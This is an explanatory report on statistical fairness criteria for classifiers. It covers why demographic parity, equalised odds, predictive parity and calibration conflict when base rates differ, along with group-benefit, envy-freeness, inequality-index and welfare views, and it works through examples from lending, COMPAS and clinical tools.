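Suppose the TPR is 0.7 and the FPR is 0.2 in both groups, but the base rates are 0.5 and 0.3. The selection rates are

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45

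0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.35

This classifier satisfies equalised odds but selects 45% of one group and 35% of the other. The gap in selection rates equals the difference in base rates times the difference between the true positive rate and the false positive rate, here 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

When groups have equal error rates, the gap between their selection rates disappears only if their base rates are equal or the TPR equals the FPR. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) prove this in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* and point out that a classifier whose TPR equals its FPR is no better than a random draw, because it selects defaulters as often as people who would repay. The gap grows as the classifier becomes more informative, and a perfect classifier's selection rates differ by as much as the base rates do. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves a similar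 result for features. If base rates differ, removing all information about group membership from the features, both overall and among people with the same true label, also removes everything that could help to predict the label.

Demographic parity is compatible with either equal true positive rates or equal false positive rates, the two conditions of equalised odds, on its own. In a mortgage example from Bargh and colleagues, 33% of experienced workers and 10% of young workers would repay on time. The bank can shortlist 30% of each group and include 70% of those in each group who would repay. But it also shortlists 10% of the experienced workers who would not repay and 26% of the young workers who would not.

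Moving towards demographic parity can also reverse a gap in error rates. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, used census-derived records of 45,222 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. They trained a small neural network to withstand deliberate tampering with its inputs. Its rate of positive predictions was 18.3 percentage points higher for men than for women, and its TPR was 8.7 points higher for men. When they added a constraint on demographic parity, the gap in positive predictions fell to 10.0 points, but the TPR became 8.7 points higher for women. These are averages over three runs, and the TPR gap had a standard deviation of about five points.

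Bargh and colleagues are concerned about regulators who check only selection rates. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, for example, recommends this check in its framework for assessing risk profiling, which does not explicitly mention error rates. But a classifier with equal selection rates can still have a large gap in errors between groups, as the fictitious police classifier C2 did. Bargh and colleagues recommend examining base rates before relying on demographic parity, even if those rates can only be estimated.

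### Predictive parity

Predictive parity means that the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive predictions that are correct, is the same for all groups. PPV is one minus the false discovery rate, so predictive parity holds exactly when there is no disparate mistreatment in false discovery rates.

The criterion became prominent in the dispute over COMPAS. ProPublica reported in 2016 that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) found that both claims were true of the data and proved that the conflict was unavoidable because the two groups had different base rates.

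The proof needs only the four outcomes from the lender's table. Let *p* be a group's base rate. True positives make up *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group, and false positives make up (1 − *p*) × FPR. Dividing the false positives by the true positives gives (1 − PPV)/PPV, and rearranging this gives

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher FPR. Suppose the PPV is 0.7 and the FNR is 0.3 in both groups, and the base rates are again 0.5 and 0.3. The FPRs are

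(0.5/0.5) × (0.3/0.7) × 0.7 = 0.30

(0.3/0.7) × (0.3/0.7) × 0.7 = 0.13

Positive predictions are correct 70% of the time in both groups, but people whose true label is negative are more than twice as likely to be labelled positive if they belong to the first group.

In Chouldechova's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so at least one of the PPV, FPR and FNR had to differ between the groups. Keeping the PPVs equal while lowering the FPR for Black defendants to the level for white defendants would mean rating about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended as low-risk. Chouldechova suggests that it may be better, at least in some cases, to give up equal PPVs, for instance by using a different threshold for each group. Letting the PPVs differ by just 0.05 allows a fairly wide range of error rates.

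### Calibrated scores

Calibration is a similar condition for scores that represent probabilities. If a score is calibrated within groups, 30% of the people in each group who score 0.3 are truly positive, and the same holds for every other score. Without calibration, a judge would have a reason to treat two defendants with the same score differently because of their race.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that three fairness conditions can hold together only if the score predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The first condition is calibration. The other two extend equalised odds to scores by requiring that truly positive people have the same average score in both groups, and that truly negative people do too.

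Their proof starts from the average score of a whole group, which for a calibrated score equals the base rate *p*. If *a* is the average score of the group's truly negative members and *b* that of its truly positive members, then

(1 − *p*) × *a* + *p* × *b* = *p*

and therefore

*a* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*)

Suppose a risk score is calibrated within each of two groups, whose base rates are 0.5 and 0.3. If truly positive people have an average score of 0.8 in both groups, truly negative people have an average score of 0.20 in the first group and 0.09 in the second. The averages for truly negative people can be equal only if the base rates are equal or the average for truly positive people is 1. If that average is 1, every truly positive person scores 1 and every truly negative person scores 0.

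The theorem applies however the scores are produced, including by human judges or by a method that uses the sensitive attribute. In an approximate version of the theorem, the closer a score comes to meeting all three conditions, the closer it must be to perfect prediction or the closer the groups must be to equal base rates.

A calibrated score does not guarantee predictive parity once someone applies a threshold to it. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and everyone above it scores 0.9 in one group and 0.6 in the other. The PPVs are then 90% and 60%, even though a given score means the same thing in both groups. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) studies how to turn calibrated scores into decisions with equal PPVs and equal false omission rates, the two versions of disparate mistreatment that Zafar and colleagues left for later. It finds which pairs of these rates are possible for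 each group and requires a pair that is possible for all groups.

### Why all five versions cannot hold at once

Zafar and colleagues concluded from the work of Chouldechova and of Kleinberg and colleagues that no classifier can avoid all five versions of disparate mistreatment at once when base rates differ. The formulas above confirm this, except for a classifier that is right about everyone or, of no practical interest, one that is wrong about everyone. If two groups have the same FPR and the same FNR but different base rates, their overall error rates match only if the FPR equals the FNR. Their false discovery rates match only if the classifier makes no false positives or no true positives. Both conditions hold only when the FPR and FNR are both 0% or both 100%.

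Labelling everyone positive does not avoid the problem. It gives every group an FPR of 100% and an FNR of 0%, but the overall error rate then equals the share of people who are truly negative, which differs between groups. C3, the fictitious police classifier, could pass all five versions because the same share of men and women were armed, two out of three in each group.

In *The impossibility of "fairness"*, Miconi (2017) sorts a wider range of measures into three families: rates among people with the same true label, such as the FPR and FNR; rates among people with the same prediction, such as the false discovery rate; and the number of positive predictions divided by the number of truly positive people. When base rates differ, a classifier that is neither perfect nor trivial can fully equalise at most one family across groups.

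### Near misses and changed assumptions

Small departures from exact equality may be tolerable. *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) finds that many useful models meet several fairness criteria within a chosen margin of error, especially when base rates are close or the PPV is high. If the base rates in the predictive parity example were 50% and 45%, the FPRs would be 30% and 25%, instead of 30% and 13%. This is consistent with Kleinberg and colleagues' approximate theorem, since the groups' base rates are nearly equal.

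A developer can also require both calibrated scores and equal error rates in the decisions based on them. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) credits Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) with working out when this is possible. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem does not rule it out, because its conditions on errors concern average scores, and two groups with different average scores can still have the same shares above their thresholds.

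The same 2026 paper questions the assumption that base rates are fixed. People may behave differently if they know how a decision rule will treat them, and a rule that takes this into account can satisfy both equalised odds and predictive parity. This result relies on a model of behaviour, so a developer working with past records cannot count on it. The conflict also need not arise when the outcome is a number rather than a yes or no, although *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) identifies conditions under which it does.

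### Which criteria can hold together

The last column of the table applies when base rates differ and the classifier does better than chance but makes some errors of each kind.

| Criterion | What must be equal across groups | Among whom | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share labelled positive | Everyone | Possible with equal opportunity or predictive equality, but not both |
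| Equal overall error rate | Share labelled wrongly | Everyone | Possible with equalised odds only if the FPR equals the FNR |
| Equal opportunity | FNR | Truly positive people | Possible with predictive equality, demographic parity or predictive parity |
| Predictive equality | FPR | Truly negative people | Possible with equal opportunity, demographic parity or predictive parity |
| Equalised odds | FPR and FNR | People with the same true label | Impossible with demographic parity or predictive parity |
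| Predictive parity | False discovery rate | People labelled positive | Possible with equal opportunity or predictive equality, but not both |
| Equal false omission rate | False omission rate | People labelled negative | Possible with predictive parity, but not with equalised odds |
| Calibration within groups | Share truly positive, which must match the score | People with the same score | Impossible with equal average scores for both true labels; sometimes possible with equalised odds for the resulting decisions |

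## When an error is a benefit and when it is a harm

An error rate measures how often a classifier misjudges the members of a group, but not whether the errors help or harm them. A false negative denies a loan to a borrower who would have repaid it but releases a defendant who will reoffend, because the positive class is favourable in lending and unfavourable in pretrial decisions.

| Application | Positive class | False positive | False negative |
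|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | Will repay | A future defaulter gets a loan | A good borrower gets no loan |
| Pretrial decisions | Will reoffend | A harmless defendant goes to jail | A future reoffender goes free |
| Student support | Will succeed | A struggling student gets no help | A successful student gets help they don't need |

*Fairness Theatre* (2026), the source of the last row, examines software that predicts which students are at risk. Here a wrongly favourable prediction is harmful, because a struggling student who is predicted to succeed misses out on support. Wrongly flagging a successful student as at risk may stigmatise that student, and it also uses up an advising slot that someone else needed.

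### Group benefit

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*, count favourable decisions instead of errors. They define a group's benefit as the share of its members who receive the favourable decision. If a positive prediction is the favourable one, this is

*B_z* = P(*ŷ* = 1 | *z*)

A second form counts only people with a given true label:

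*B_z* = P(*ŷ* = 1 | *z*, *y* = 1)

Their example of the second form is the share of defendants who get bail among those who would not reoffend. The positive class in this paper is people who do not reoffend, whereas in the same researchers' COMPAS experiment it was people who do. The link between benefit and error rates therefore depends on the coding:

| Share who get the favourable decision | If the favourable class is positive (lending) | If the favourable class is negative (predicting reoffending) |
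|---|---|---|
| Among people whose true label is favourable | 1 − FNR | 1 − FPR |
| Among people whose true label is unfavourable | FPR | FNR |

Under either coding, equal false negative rates and equal false positive rates across groups mean that the groups benefit equally among people with the same true label. Demographic parity requires groups to benefit equally regardless of true label. Zafar and colleagues therefore treat demographic parity, equal opportunity and the absence of disparate mistreatment as the same requirement of equal benefit, with benefit defined differently in each.

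Only two of the five versions of disparate mistreatment compare how often groups receive the beneficial decision. The false discovery and false omission rates compare people who received the same prediction, and therefore the same decision. If a lender approves everyone it expects to repay, all of them get the loan, whatever their group and however many later default. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a decision maker who must equalise the false discovery rate may also do best by releasing the highest-risk defendants in one group, which is a perverse result.

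The overall error rate has a different defect, which is that it adds mistakes that help people to mistakes that hurt them. *Facets of Disparate Impact* (2025) proposes a measure that subtracts one from the other. Its "marginal benefit" is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision minus the share whose true label is favourable. Correct decisions cancel out, so that

overall error rate = helpful errors + harmful errors

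marginal benefit = helpful errors − harmful errors

with both kinds of error expressed as shares of the whole group.

### The COMPAS figures

The difference matters in the COMPAS data. Without fairness constraints, the classifier that Zafar and colleagues trained on these records had an FPR of 0.35 for Black defendants and 0.17 for white defendants, and an FNR of 0.31 and 0.61. These are the error rates of their own classifier, not of the COMPAS scores. With reoffending rates of 52% and 39%, they give the following numbers:

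| Per 1,000 defendants | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 520 | 390 |
| Did not reoffend | 480 | 610 |
| Reoffenders labelled low-risk (helpful errors) | 161 | 238 |
| Non-reoffenders labelled high-risk (harmful errors) | 168 | 104 |
| All errors | 329 | 342 |
| Helpful minus harmful errors | −7 | +134 |
| Labelled low-risk | 473 | 744 |

The overall error rates for the two groups are about 33% and 34%, so comparing only these rates would show almost no disparate mistreatment. But errors about Black defendants were almost evenly split between helping and harming them, while errors about white defendants helped them more than twice as often as they harmed them.

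Suppose a judge released everyone with a low-risk label and detained everyone else. Among defendants who would not reoffend, 65% of Black and 83% of white defendants would go free. Among those who would reoffend, 31% of Black and 61% of white defendants would go free. White defendants do better in both cases, and Zafar and colleagues describe the classifier as giving white defendants a relative advantage.

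The false discovery rate, which is the share of defendants labelled high-risk who did not reoffend, was about 41% for white defendants and 32% for Black defendants. Anyone who judged the classifier by this rate would conclude that it treated white defendants worse, although white defendants who would not reoffend were only half as likely as Black defendants who would not reoffend to be labelled high-risk.

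### When people do not all want the same decision

Group benefit assumes that one decision is better for everybody. Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, call predictions polar when this holds. A higher credit rating or a lower recidivism score is always better for the person it describes, even if it is inaccurate. Many medical predictions are non-polar. A patient gains nothing from a mistakenly low estimate of their risk, because patient and doctor both want an accurate estimate to weigh a treatment's benefits against its harms.

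Some medical predictions are also polar. Patients want to rank high when a hospital rations organs, and low when an agency uses a score to screen for child abuse. Paulus and Kent argue that fairness between groups is an issue only for polar predictions, where people's claims conflict, although biased data can make a non-polar prediction worse for one group than another.

With non-polar predictions, both kinds of error can hurt the patient, and a narrower gap in one error rate may be a poor measure of patients' outcomes. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, examined a possible example, UTICalc, which estimates the risk of a urinary tract infection in young children with a fever. If the risk is 2% or more, the tool recommends inserting a catheter to get a urine sample. After the tool's developers replaced race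 with two other predictors, the child's history of infections and the duration of the fever, the gap in true positive rates between Black children and other children narrowed significantly.

Anderson and colleagues then built a decision tree of the possible tests, treatments and outcomes, gave each path a value based on its cost in dollars, and calculated the average value for each group. The new version changed the catheter recommendation for 34 of 112 Black children, mostly from no to yes, and for 43 of 180 other children, mostly from yes to no. The average value for all children stayed at 0.95. The gap between the groups fell from 0.015 to 0.007, which Anderson and colleagues report was not statistically significant (p = 0.44).

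The study's conclusion that fairer predictions did not lead to fairer outcomes rests on weak evidence, because the estimated gap more than halved and the change was simply not statistically significant. The reported standard deviation of the change, 0.0027, is also hard to reconcile with the high p-value. Dollar costs are a rough measure of what a child gains or suffers.

A decision that everyone wants may not be good for everyone who gets it. Someone who gets a loan and defaults may end up worse off than someone the bank refused. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) therefore gives a separate value to each combination of decision and true outcome, and judges a policy by the average value for each group. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) likewise builds fairness measures from four values that the user chooses.

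The invented lender from earlier in this report had the same FPR and FNR in both groups. In the first group, 48% of applicants got a loan and repaid it, and 10% got one and defaulted. In the second, the shares were 24% and 17.5%. Suppose that a repaid loan is worth 1 to the borrower, a refusal 0 and a default −2. The average values are then

First group: 0.48 × 1 + 0.10 × (−2) = 0.28

Second group: 0.24 × 1 + 0.175 × (−2) = −0.11

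On these assumptions, the second group would be better off if the lender refused all its members, even though the classifier satisfies equalised odds. If a default costs the borrower only 1, the second group's average is slightly positive, at 0.065.

Equal error rates guarantee the same average value across groups for people with the same true label if each decision is worth as much to one group as to the other. But its worth may differ between groups. *First-See-Then-Design* points out that a harmful decision may do less damage to people with more resources or a stronger support network.

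### Preferred treatment and preferred impact

Groups can also benefit equally when they all benefit little. Zafar and colleagues propose two conditions that allow groups to have different benefits, as long as each group would prefer its own results to a particular alternative.

Preferred treatment applies when groups have separate classifiers. Each group must get at least as much benefit from its own classifier as it would from any other group's:

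*B_z*(*θ_z*) ≥ *B_z*(*θ_z′*) for all groups *z* and *z′*

The idea comes from envy-freeness, a standard in the economics of fair division. A division is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share.

Preferred impact compares a classifier *θ* with another classifier, *θ′*, that gives all groups equal benefit. Every group must do at least as well under *θ*:

*B_z*(*θ*) ≥ *B_z*(*θ′*) for every group *z*

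This condition draws on John Nash's bargaining problem, in which two parties negotiate how to divide something and each falls back on a fixed amount if they fail to agree. Here, the equal-benefit classifier serves as the fallback.

Zafar and colleagues illustrate both conditions with 300 men, of whom 100 are truly positive, and 300 women, of whom 200 are truly positive. One feature predicts the label well for women, and another predicts it well for men.

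| Classifier | Men's benefit | Women's benefit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate single rule | 0% | 67% | 83% |
| Most accurate single rule with equal benefit | 22% | 22% | 72% |
| Separate rules for men and women | 33% | 67% | 100% |

Compared with separate rules, requiring equal benefit lowers the women's benefit by 45 percentage points and the men's by 11. Separate rules also satisfy preferred treatment because, as Zafar and colleagues explain in a talk on the paper, neither sex would get any favourable decisions under the other's rule.

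But the result depends on which rule equal benefit is compared with. Compared with the most accurate single rule, equal benefit raises the men's share from 0% to 22%. Equal benefit is pointless only if the decision maker is free to use separate rules for men and women, which require knowing each person's sex and so amount to disparate treatment.

The example is also an argument against demographic parity, not against equal error rates. The separate rules make no errors, so they are free of disparate mistreatment in all five versions. The equal-benefit rule does have disparate mistreatment, since its figures imply that it accepts about 67 of the 100 truly positive men and 67 of the 200 truly positive women, an FNR of about 33% for men and 67% for women.

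The same reasoning can count against equal error rates when a classifier is imperfect. In the earlier lottery example, a lender lowered the approval rate for creditworthy applicants in one group from 80% to 50% to match the other group. The original classifier approved a larger share of creditworthy applicants in the first group and the same share in the second, so it offers preferred impact over the equalised one.

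Both conditions can be very weak. Any single rule applied to everyone automatically satisfies preferred treatment, including the one that gives the men nothing. Preferred impact is easy to satisfy if the equal-benefit classifier used for comparison approves hardly anyone.

Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that they define a group's preference only by its share of favourable decisions, so some members may lose under the classifier their group prefers. They also accept that equality may sometimes be the goal in itself. They argue for relaxing it partly because, in their experiments, classifiers trained under either condition alone were more accurate than those trained for equal benefit.

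Gajane and Pechenizkiy (2017), in *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning*, add that people may disagree about which outcome is beneficial. They also cite earlier work in economics to argue that freedom from envy is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. A group may envy nobody and still have a grievance, as the men in the example would under the single rule.

Applying envy-freeness to individuals instead of groups creates a different problem. Kim, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Informed Fairness*, imagine a careers fair at which three equally qualified students each want an interview with a different employer. Giving all three their first choice is envy-free. If a fourth student with much lower grades wants one of the same interviews and gets none, the arrangement is no longer envy-free, although it hardly seems unfair. When everyone wants the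 same thing, such as a loan, envy-freeness would require giving every applicant the same chance of getting it, whether or not they could repay.

Kim and colleagues suggest requiring similar treatment for similarly qualified people, unless a person prefers the treatment they got. This exception helps when people want different things, but it disappears when everyone wants the loan.

### Measuring benefit with an inequality index

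None of these conditions shows which of two unfair classifiers is worse. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, answer this with indices that economists developed to measure income inequality. They give each person a benefit of

*b* = *ŷ* − *y* + 1

where 1 is the favourable label and 0 the unfavourable one. People who get the label they deserve have a benefit of 1. Those who get the favourable label undeservedly have 2, and those who deserve it but do not get it have 0.

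For *n* people with an average benefit of *μ*, one version of their index is

*I* = (1/2*n*) Σ [(*b*/*μ*)² − 1]

It equals zero when everyone's benefit is the same and rises as benefits spread out. Speicher and colleagues compare two classifiers, here called A and B, on ten people in three groups:

| Group | True labels | Benefits under A | Average | Benefits under B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
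| Red | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 2 | 1 |
| Green | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 2, 2 | 1.25 | 2, 0, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Blue | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0, 2, 1, 1 | 1 |

The average over all ten people is 1 under both classifiers. The squared benefits add up to 14 under A and 16 under B, so

A: (14 − 10)/20 = 0.2

B: (16 − 10)/20 = 0.3

B is more unfair than A by this measure. The index splits into inequality between groups, which would remain if everyone got their group's average, and inequality within groups. The between-group part is 0.025 for A and zero for B, because B's helpful and harmful errors cancel out in every group. B therefore treats the groups equally on average, but it treats individuals less equally than A does and makes six errors to A's four.

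For the COMPAS figures above, the index is about 0.15 when a low-risk label counts as the favourable one. Inequality between Black and white defendants accounts for only 0.002 of that, a little over 1%. This small share doesn't mean the racial gap is trivial, because a single wrong decision moves a person's benefit to 0 or 2, while the group averages are 0.99 and 1.13. Differences between individuals will therefore account for most of the index for almost any classifier that makes many errors.

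Unlike a simple difference in error rates, the index takes account of group size. In another of Speicher and colleagues' examples, group A contains 70% of the truly negative people and group B the other 30%. If the FPRs are 80% in A and 60% in B, inequality between the groups is 0.06. Swapping the rates lowers it to 0.04, although the gap is still 20 percentage points.

In this calculation, a correct negative label counts as a benefit of 1 and a false positive as 0. That suits a jail decision, where a false positive is harmful. If a false positive is an undeserved loan and counts as the benefit instead, the two figures become 0.008 and 0.010, and their order reverses. The same error rates can make either classifier look worse, depending on who gains from the mistake.

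An inequality index also does not measure whether anyone is better off. If classifier A refused the two green people who got the favourable label undeservedly, its index would fall from 0.2 to 0.125, even though those two people would lose and nobody would gain.

### When maximising welfare leads to equal error rates

A social welfare function takes account of both how much people have and how equally they share it. Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, ask whether a decision maker who maximised such a function would end up satisfying any of the usual fairness criteria. In their model, each person has a baseline level of welfare and gains a certain amount if selected, for instance for a loan or a job interview. The decision maker can select a fixed number of people and tries to maximise

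*W* = (1/(1 − *α*)) Σ *u*^(1 − *α*)

where *u* is a person's final welfare. The number *α* sets the weight on fairness. At *α* = 0, only total welfare matters. As *α* grows, the welfare of the worst-off counts for more, until nothing else matters. At *α* = 1, the formula becomes the sum of the logarithms of *u*, which corresponds to Nash's solution to the bargaining problem.

Suppose a lender has one loan to give. One applicant has a baseline of 1 and would gain 1, while a poorer applicant has a baseline of 0.5 and would gain 0.6. With *α* = 0, the lender chooses the richer applicant, who would gain more. With *α* = 1, the lender compares log 2 − log 1 = 0.69 with log 1.1 − log 0.5 = 0.79 and chooses the poorer applicant.

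Chen and colleagues apply this to a protected group with a lower baseline and a lower share of qualified people. They ask when the best policy satisfies equal opportunity, which they call equalised odds, and prove that this happens in two cases:

- The decision maker selects from each group in proportion to its share of qualified people, and no group runs out of them.
- The decision maker selects every qualified person in both groups.

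In their example, 50% of the protected group, 65% of everyone else and 60% of the whole population are qualified. If the decision maker can select 25% of the population, equal opportunity requires selecting 21% of the protected group and 27% of the others, while demographic parity requires selecting 25% of each. Raising *α*, the weight on fairness, shifts selections towards the protected group, so equal opportunity generally corresponds to a smaller *α* than demographic parity does.

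Demographic parity usually corresponds to an *α* below 1. At *α* = 1, the value best supported in the literature, the best policy often selects the protected group at a higher rate than everyone else. By this standard, equal opportunity results in too few selections from a disadvantaged group.

If there are as many places as qualified people, equal opportunity holds only when the decision maker selects exactly the qualified people. Any further adjustment in favour of the worse-off group would violate this criterion, so Chen and colleagues consider equal opportunity unsuitable as a measure of fairness in that situation.

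The conclusions change if being selected can harm people. In one scenario, a third of the protected group would be harmed by getting a mortgage because they would fail to repay it and face eviction. If the lender has to approve more than two thirds of the population, no value of *α* leads to demographic parity, since parity would require lending to people whom the loan would hurt.

The model assumes that the decision maker knows how much each person would gain, and that qualified people gain more than unqualified people in the same group. The decision maker therefore selects all of a group's qualified members before any unqualified ones. In the first of the two cases, the FPR is zero in both groups and equalised odds holds in full. But qualified people who miss out do so because there are too few places, not because anyone misjudged them. The model can show how to ration a benefit fairly,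 but it is little help in understanding a classifier that cannot tell who is qualified. According to a summary of this research in a later workshop volume, *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (2024), a suitable *α* can also achieve a desired degree of parity across several groups at once.

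## What theory says about who gains and who loses

Levelling down means reaching equality by making at least one group worse off and none better off. The lottery described earlier did this, because creditworthy applicants in one group lost loans and nobody gained. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* finds that a fairness constraint could do the same in simulations of an advertising platform, leaving men worse off and women no better off. This stopped happening when the platform had to show as many relevant ads in total as before. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) warns that Meta could meet the terms of a legal settlement by levelling down, because the terms allow the total number of relevant ads shown to fall.

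Whether a group gains or loses depends on the starting point and the measure of benefit. In most theorems, the starting point is the classifier that the decision maker would choose without any constraint, and the measure of benefit is usually how often the group gets the favourable decision.

### The best possible classifiers

In *Fairness May Backfire*, Yang, Chang and Chen (2026) ask when a fairness constraint helps or harms each group. They study the best possible classifier given full knowledge of how features, groups and true labels are distributed in the population. If even this classifier levels down, the cause can't be a small sample or a poor training method.

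Let *η* be the probability that a person is truly positive, or qualified, given everything the classifier may use. Without a constraint, the best classifier accepts everyone for whom *η* is above a cut-off *c*. The cut-off depends on the weight given to each kind of error, and equals 0.5 if the weights are equal.

Now suppose that the gap between the groups in some rate must not exceed a tolerance *δ*. Yang and colleagues consider three rates, one at a time: the selection rate (demographic parity), the true positive rate (equal opportunity) and the false positive rate (predictive equality). In each case, the best classifier accepts a person if

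*η* > *c* + *λν*

Here *ν* measures how much accepting that person widens the gap, and is negative if it narrows it. The number *λ* is just large enough to bring the gap within the tolerance. The threshold is therefore higher for people whose acceptance would widen the gap and lower for those whose acceptance would narrow it.

The advantaged group is the one with the higher rate before the constraint. If the classifier is attribute-aware, accepting a member of that group never narrows the gap, and accepting a member of the disadvantaged group never widens it. So the constraint can only raise the threshold for the advantaged group and lower it for the disadvantaged group. The advantaged group's rate therefore never rises, and the disadvantaged group's never falls. A stricter tolerance pushes each rate further in the same direction.

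The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of accepted people who are qualified, moves the other way. In the advantaged group, the classifier drops the accepted people who are least likely to be qualified, so PPV rises or stays the same. In the disadvantaged group, it adds people less likely to be qualified than those it already accepted, so PPV falls or stays the same. Yang and colleagues worry about this in lending, because borrowers who default are worse off and a rise in defaults can make the whole group look riskier.

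### When the classifier cannot use the group

An attribute-blind classifier must make the same decision about any two people with the same features. Zafar and colleagues' method produces one when the developer leaves the sensitive attribute out of the features.

Such a classifier can respond only to how common certain features are in each group. For equal opportunity, with the advantaged group coded as 1,

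*ν(x)* = (*a₁(x)* − *a₀(x)*) / *s(x)*

where *a₁(x)* and *a₀(x)* are the shares of each group's qualified people who have features *x*, and *s(x)* is the share of the whole population who have them. Yang and colleagues call features with a positive *ν* advantaged-like and those with a negative *ν* disadvantaged-like. The constraint raises the threshold for people with advantaged-like features and lowers it for people with disadvantaged-like features, whatever their actual group.

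Yang and colleagues use the term "masked candidates" for people whose features are typical of the other group. When the threshold rises for features typical of the advantaged group, masked members of the disadvantaged group can lose their places along with everyone else who has those features. When it falls for features typical of the disadvantaged group, masked members of the advantaged group can gain places. Both groups' rates can therefore rise or fall together, which cannot happen with an attribute-aware classifier under the same constraint.

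In an invented example, groups A and B each have 100 qualified applicants, and the available features sort everyone into three cells, P, Q and R.

| Cell | Qualified, A | Qualified, B | Unqualified, A | Unqualified, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Q | 40 | 10 | 32 | 8 |
| R | 10 | 40 | 150 | 150 |

A classifier that makes as few errors as possible accepts everyone in P and Q, where most people are qualified, and rejects everyone in R. It accepts 90 of A's qualified applicants and 60 of B's, so B is the disadvantaged group.

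Suppose the true positive rates (TPRs) now have to be equal. A blind classifier can't separate A from B within a cell. Accepting Q raises A's TPR by 30 percentage points more than B's, and accepting R raises B's by 30 points more than A's, so the classifier can equalise the TPRs only by accepting the same share of both cells. Rejecting Q adds 10 errors, while accepting R would add 250, so the best blind rule accepts only P.

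An aware classifier can lose less by rejecting three quarters of A's members in Q, chosen at random, and leaving every decision about B unchanged.

| Rule | TPR, A | TPR, B | PPV, A | PPV, B | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 90% | 60% | 68% | 77% | 110 |
| Best blind rule with equal TPRs | 50% | 50% | 83% | 83% | 120 |
| Best aware rule with equal TPRs | 60% | 60% | 77% | 77% | 116 |

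The blind rule makes both groups worse off, because forty qualified members of A and ten of B lose their places. The ten from B are masked candidates, because the features in Q are four times as common among A's qualified applicants as among B's.

Under the aware rule, A loses and B neither gains nor loses, so this is still levelling down. The result is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that the disadvantaged group's TPR will not fall.

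Equality without losses is possible in this example, but it requires more errors. A blind rule that accepted all of P and 80% of both Q and R would give both groups a TPR of 90%, with 312 errors. An aware rule could reach the same rates with about 193 errors by accepting three quarters of B's members in R. A decision maker who cares only about minimising errors would choose neither rule. To rule out levelling down, the constraint would also have to limit how far rates may fall, as the requirement to keep showing the same number of ads did in the advertising simulations.

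### The separation condition

Yang and colleagues give a condition under which a blind classifier must move both groups in the same direction. For each set of features, they calculate

*ζ(x)* = (*η(x)* − *c*) / *ν(x)*

This is the value of *λ* at which the decision about people with those features changes. In the example, *ζ* is about 0.03 for Q and 0.74 for R. Cell P has *ν* = 0, so the constraint never affects it. As *λ* increases from zero, Q switches to rejection long before R would switch to acceptance, and rejecting Q is enough to close the gap.

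With the advantaged group coded as 1, the theorem has two parts:

- If no advantaged-like features have a higher *ζ* than any disadvantaged-like features, neither group's rate can rise.
- If all disadvantaged-like features have a lower *ζ* than all advantaged-like features, neither group's rate can fall.

Both groups can gain if the numbers of unqualified people are different. Suppose Q had only 5 unqualified people and R only 60. Rejecting Q would then add 45 errors, while accepting R would add 10. The best blind rule would accept all three cells, raising the TPR to 100% in both groups.

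The theorem assumes that features vary continuously, so that no large block of people sits exactly on the threshold. The three cells violate this assumption, so the aware rule needs a lottery, but the blind results follow the same pattern.

The condition is hard to meet because *ζ* is negative for disadvantaged-like people whom the unconstrained classifier already accepts, even though the constraint can never cause them to be rejected. So the condition for both rates to fall can hold only if the unconstrained classifier accepts nobody with disadvantaged-like features, and the condition for both to rise can hold only if it accepts everybody with advantaged-like features. Most real classifiers probably do neither. The two groups' rates may then move in the same direction or in opposite directions, and a group's rate may fall and then rise as the tolerance gets stricter. The theorem proves that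 levelling down can happen even with a perfectly built classifier, but not that it is common.

### Limits of the attribute-aware guarantee

The guarantee for the disadvantaged group applies only when a single rate is constrained, so it does not extend to equalised odds, which constrains two. Suppose a lender knows each applicant's group and has a score with two values, high and low, and each group has 1,000 applicants.

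| Group | Qualified, high score | Unqualified, high score | Qualified, low score | Unqualified, low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 360 | 300 | 40 | 300 |
| B | 120 | 0 | 80 | 800 |

The lender makes the fewest errors, 420, by accepting everyone with a high score. The TPR is then 90% for A and 60% for B, and the false positive rate (FPR) is 50% for A and 0% for B. To equalise only the TPRs, the lender can refuse a third of A's high scorers. That raises total errors to 440 and changes nothing for B.

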